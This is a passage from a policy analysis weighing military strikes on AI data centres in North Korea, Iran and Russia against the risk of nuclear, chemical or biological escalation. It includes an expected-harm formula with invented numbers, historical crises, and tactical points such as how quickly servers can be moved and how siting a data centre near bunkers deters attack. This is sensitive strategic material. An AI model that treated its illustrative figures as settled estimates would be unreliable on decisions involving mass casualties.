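North Korea also has allies in Russia, through a 2024 partnership treaty, and China, through a 1961 defence treaty. It cited the treaty with Russia to justify sending more than 11,000 soldiers to fight for Russia in late 2024, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025). Russia might defend North Korea in return. Russia's nuclear doctrine covers ballistic missile attacks on its allies, but Belarus is the only ally it covers against a purely conventional threat to sovereignty. An American strike on North Korea with bombers instead of ballistic missiles would therefore be further from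 meeting Russia's stated conditions for nuclear use.

### Iran's uranium and the debate over a bomb

Iran could not use a nuclear weapon in response to a strike unless it had already built one in secret. Otherwise, it would have to enrich its uranium further, turn the enriched gas into metal, shape the metal and assemble a working device. Enrichment might take only weeks with enough working centrifuges, but the remaining steps would probably take months or longer.

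Inspectors can't tell how far Iran's nuclear work has gone. On 13 November 2026, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, reported that it still could not verify the location or condition of Iran's highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. About 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium is also unaccounted for. The IAEA does not know exactly where Iran's declared enrichment plant at Isfahan is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

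The agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material to weapons, because it lacks information. The uranium could be under rubble, in storage or in a secret workshop. The agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran denies seeking a bomb.

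For decades Iranian officials have cited Ali Khamenei's fatwa (religious ruling) against nuclear weapons. His son and successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, has not issued a decree overturning it. In late November 2026 the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the doctrine had not changed and that Russia and China opposed changing it, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says its allies, China and Russia, oppose change in nuclear doctrine*.

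Other Iranians want to reconsider. General Mohammad Jafar Asadi suggested that rulings on making nuclear weapons could change over time, according to Shafaq News' *Iranian general*. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and building a stronger deterrent an unavoidable necessity, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *ABD'nin başlattığı savaş, kabusunu gerçeğe dönüştürüyor*. But in September the security council's secretary, Mohsen Rezaei, had said that Iran had not decided to leave, according to Report's *Iran says US, Israeli actions could justify withdrawal from NPT* (2026).

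Isfahani (2026) argues in an opinion piece, *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*, that Iran is racing towards a bomb and the missiles to carry it. His evidence is better for the missiles than for the bomb. In March Iran fired two missiles at the base on Diego Garcia, about 4,000 km away and twice its declared range limit, although Tehran denied the launch. In October the new leader's website published an order to answer any threat with "no geographical limit".

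Iran's official policy against building a bomb was therefore probably still in force at the end of November 2026, though support for changing it was growing. Advocates of a bomb argue that the policy failed to protect Iran's nuclear sites. Bombing an Iranian data centre would give them another example, so the main nuclear danger from such a strike is that Iran builds a bomb afterwards.

### What is known about chemical and biological programmes

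| State | American assessment | The state's reply | Confidence, from public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | An offensive biological programme and an undeclared chemical one | Denies both; says it finished destroying its chemical stockpile in 2017 | High that it has nerve agents; moderate on biological weapons |
| North Korea | Chemical weapons and an offensive biological programme | Denies having either | High on chemical weapons; low to moderate on biological ones |
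| Iran | Continuing research on both for offensive purposes | Denies it; points to its own victims of Iraqi gas | Moderate on research; low on weapons ready for use |

These assessments come from the US State Department's yearly reports on arms-control treaties and the intelligence agencies' 2025 threat assessment. The best evidence comes from assassination attempts. Laboratories identified a Novichok nerve agent after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, and Britain blamed Russia. In 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong Un's half-brother at a Malaysian airport, an attack widely attributed to North Korea. Neither case shows how much of these agents a state could use in a war. South Korea has not published a method for its often-repeated estimate that the North has 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons.

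Biological programmes are harder to assess, because a laboratory can use the same equipment to work on vaccines and weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A government's denial is weak evidence by itself. After anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Moscow blamed bad meat for more than a decade. Accusations need evidence too, because the claims made before 2003 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons were mistaken.

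Iran's fatwa also covers chemical and biological weapons, according to Sözcü. If Iran's leaders abandoned the ruling to build a nuclear bomb, they might remove a restraint on those weapons too.

### How the three kinds of weapon differ

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely purpose after a strike | Deter a further attack, destroy bases or cities | Disable airbases and ports, spread fear | Covert revenge |
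| Time to take effect | Minutes after launch | Minutes to hours after release | Days to weeks |
| Finding who did it | Quick if a missile carried it | Days to months | Months to years, if ever |
| Likely effect | Tens of thousands to millions of deaths | From a few deaths to thousands | From no deaths to a pandemic |

Nuclear weapons matter most for deterrence, because everyone knows that they work and that Russia and North Korea have them. A biological weapon cannot deter anyone who doesn't know about it, and it would do little to stop an air campaign because it acts slowly. A contagious disease could also spread back to the country that released it.

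Chemical weapons are more useful on a battlefield. North Korea could fire nerve agent at the airbases the attackers flew from and force ground crews to work in heavy protective suits. Most soldiers with masks and training would survive, but nearby civilians would be much more vulnerable. In 1988 Iraqi chemical attacks killed up to 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja. In 1995 a cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway but killed only about a dozen people, partly because the sarin was impure.

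A false report of chemical weapons use could also lead to nuclear use, because Russia's doctrine permits a nuclear response to chemical or biological weapons. Bombing a chip plant could prompt such a report, since doctors treating people poisoned by the plant's arsine gas might at first suspect a chemical weapon. A disease outbreak after a strike could cause similar confusion for much longer. After someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to name the scientist it held responsible.

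### Three crises that stopped short

In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river. That August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. China's leaders took the threat seriously enough to return to border talks, which supports the view that threats of force can work. But they also feared that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. In October, within a few weeks of the return to negotiations, they left Beijing and the army went on high alert, apparently including its few nuclear missiles.

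Iraq had chemical and biological weapons ready during the 1991 Gulf War. It later told UN inspectors that it had filled 25 missile warheads and about 160 bombs with anthrax, botulinum toxin or aflatoxin. The American-led coalition bombed Iraq for weeks, hitting suspected weapons plants among other targets, but Iraq did not use its chemical or biological weapons. American leaders had threatened terrible consequences if it did. The same warning covered burning Kuwait's oil wells, but Iraq set fire to more than 600 of them, so the threat alone does not fully explain Iraq's restraint. The coalition also aimed only to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein could expect to remain in power.

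This restraint was less secure than it looks. Inspectors reported that Iraq had authorised commanders in advance to fire these weapons if Baghdad suffered a nuclear attack. A false report of such an attack, combined with a broken telephone line, might have led them to fire.

In the spring of 1994 North Korea removed fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. It could extract enough plutonium from the fuel for several bombs. The US defence secretary, William Perry, had a plan to destroy the site with precision weapons. He believed the plan would work but did not recommend it because he expected it to start a war. American commanders estimated that such a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first 90 days. Former president Jimmy Carter then went to Pyongyang and helped arrange a freeze on plutonium production, which lasted until 2002. North Korea tested its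 first bomb in 2006.

Most of the harm North Korea could have done in 1994 would have come from artillery and ordinary troops, since it had at most one or two nuclear weapons. It now has dozens. According to a 2017 estimate published by 38 North, a website on North Korea, nuclear attacks on Seoul and Tokyo could kill about 2 million people. If the risk was too high to justify bombing a plutonium plant in 1994, bombing a North Korean data centre today would be even harder to justify.

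### When a regime expects to fall

Leaders hold back from using their worst weapons partly because they have something to lose. Let *h* be a leader's estimate of his chance of surviving if he holds back, and *u* his estimate if he uses them. If survival is all he cares about, he holds back while

*h* > *u*

A leader in Saddam's position in 1991 who put *h* at 80 percent and *u* at 5 percent would have had an excellent reason for restraint. A leader who believes that enemy troops are coming to kill him might put *h* at 2 percent. If *u* is still 5 percent, his best chance is to use the weapons and hope that the shock stops the attack.

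In each of the three crises, the threatened government had good reason to think it would survive if it held back. The crises are therefore weak evidence of what a regime would do if it were about to fall. No foreign attack has overthrown a government armed with nuclear weapons, so there is no direct evidence of how such a government would act.

Some governments have fallen without using their remaining chemical weapons in battle, which is somewhat reassuring. Nazi Germany had thousands of tonnes of the nerve agent tabun in 1945, and Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya still had some mustard agent when it fell in 2011. But German leaders feared retaliation in kind, much of Libya's agent was not loaded into weapons, and neither government had a weapon that could destroy an enemy city in a single strike.

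The 2026 war is also an imperfect test. Iran answered the killing of its supreme leader with missiles and drones, but its government survived and named a successor within weeks, and Iran had no known nuclear weapon to use. Other leaders may still conclude from the killing that an attacker who starts by striking technical sites will eventually try to kill them.

### The break-even condition

A strike reduces expected harm only if the danger it removes is greater than the danger it adds. Let *f* be the fall in the probability of an AI catastrophe, *A* the harm from that catastrophe, *g* the added probability of a mass-casualty war and *M* the harm from that war. The condition is

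*f* × *A* > *g* × *M*

The earlier comparison between attacking and waiting used the whole chance that an attack would start a war. Here *g* is only the amount by which attacking raises the chance of war, because a state that waits also runs some risk of war.

The numbers that follow are invented to show how the condition works. Suppose the project has a 1 percent chance of leading to a catastrophe, and an attack has a 50 percent chance of stopping it. Suppose also that there is an 80 percent chance that, if this project stopped, another developer would cause the same catastrophe anyway. Then

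*f* = 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001

Suppose *A* is 1 billion deaths, *g* is 5 percent and *M* is 5 million deaths. The strike then saves 0.001 × 1 billion = 1 million expected lives and causes 0.05 × 5 million = 250,000 expected deaths, so it passes the test by a factor of four.

Changing one input at a time can reverse the result:

| Input | Range tried | Expected lives saved for each life lost |
|---|---|---|
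| Fall in the probability of AI catastrophe, *f* | 0.00001 to 0.05 | 0.04 to 200 |
| Harm of AI catastrophe, *A* | 100 million to 8 billion deaths | 0.4 to 32 |
| Added probability of war, *g* | 0.01 to 0.3 | 20 down to 0.7 |
| Harm of war, *M* | 500,000 to 50 million deaths | 40 down to 0.4 |

Any of the four inputs can change the decision, but *f* matters most because people's estimates of it differ by a factor of thousands. It also has the least evidence, since nobody has observed an AI catastrophe and few agree on how much computing power one would take.

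The value of *f* depends partly on other developers, which is easy to overlook. Bombing a small project in Iran removes little of the total danger if American and Chinese companies are running far larger ones. If all the leading states had stopped such projects, the chance that someone else would cause the same catastrophe might fall from 80 percent to near zero, and *f* would rise fivefold to 0.005.

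*f* could even be negative. If bombing drove a state to rebuild in secret with more money and less care, as Iraq did with its nuclear programme after 1981, the strike would increase the danger from AI as well as the danger of war. Then even the worst estimate of an AI catastrophe could not justify the strike.

For Russia, *M* is decisive too. A nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill a billion people or more, including deaths from famine caused by the smoke. With *A* also at 1 billion, *f* has to exceed *g*, so a strike that added a 1 percent chance of such a war would have to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than 1 percentage point, ten times the value in the example.

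The condition leaves out the people the bombing itself would kill, the harm from a conventional war, and who bears the risk. If Washington bombed a North Korean data centre, many of the people in danger would be in Seoul and Tokyo, and their governments might weigh the risks differently from Washington.

### Could limits and warnings contain the danger?

Some critics think the danger rules out using force against a nuclear-armed state. The target deliberately keeps its thresholds for nuclear use vague, and it cannot verify an attacker's promise to hit only one building. Such promises have been less credible since Israel and the United States killed Iran's leader eight months after bombing its nuclear sites. A North Korean officer who saw bombers approaching would have reason to expect an attack on the country's leadership.

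Even peaceful steps such as inspections can now look like preparation for an attack. The Business Times notes that military action against Iran has twice followed IAEA findings. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as legal cover, and says it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack. A state told to admit AI inspectors could make the same argument.

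Those who think the risk is manageable would have the attacker tell the target state what it is attacking and what it will leave alone. The attacker would avoid striking the state's leaders, its nuclear forces and the communications between them. Hendrycks and colleagues also want data centres to be far from cities.

Some past attacks that came with advance warning did not escalate. The United States warned Russia before it fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase in April 2017, and Russia did not retaliate with force. In June 2025 Iran gave notice before it fired at the American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed within about a day. But neither attack hit the territory of a nuclear power, and in each case both sides wanted to avoid a larger war.

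These measures mainly reduce the risk of a mistake. They help less if a leader retaliates on purpose or an ally decides to fight. The case for relying on them is strongest for Iran, which has no known nuclear weapon to launch in a panic. They could lower the risk with North Korea, but one misunderstanding could still kill more than a million people. Even a well-managed strike on Russia would be very hard to justify because the possible harm is so large.

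Warning also gives the target time to move equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits in 1,250 servers of about 130 kg each, which ten large trucks could carry. If 25 teams each removed one server every half hour, they would finish in about a day. With an hour's warning, most of the staff could escape, but the teams could remove only about 400 chips. A fab's owner could save much less in a day, because a modern lithography machine weighs many tonnes and takes weeks to move and set up again.

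A state that expects a strike can put its data centre under a city or beside a nuclear command bunker. The attacker would then have to accept many more civilian deaths, or risk making the strike look like an attempt to disable the country's nuclear forces.
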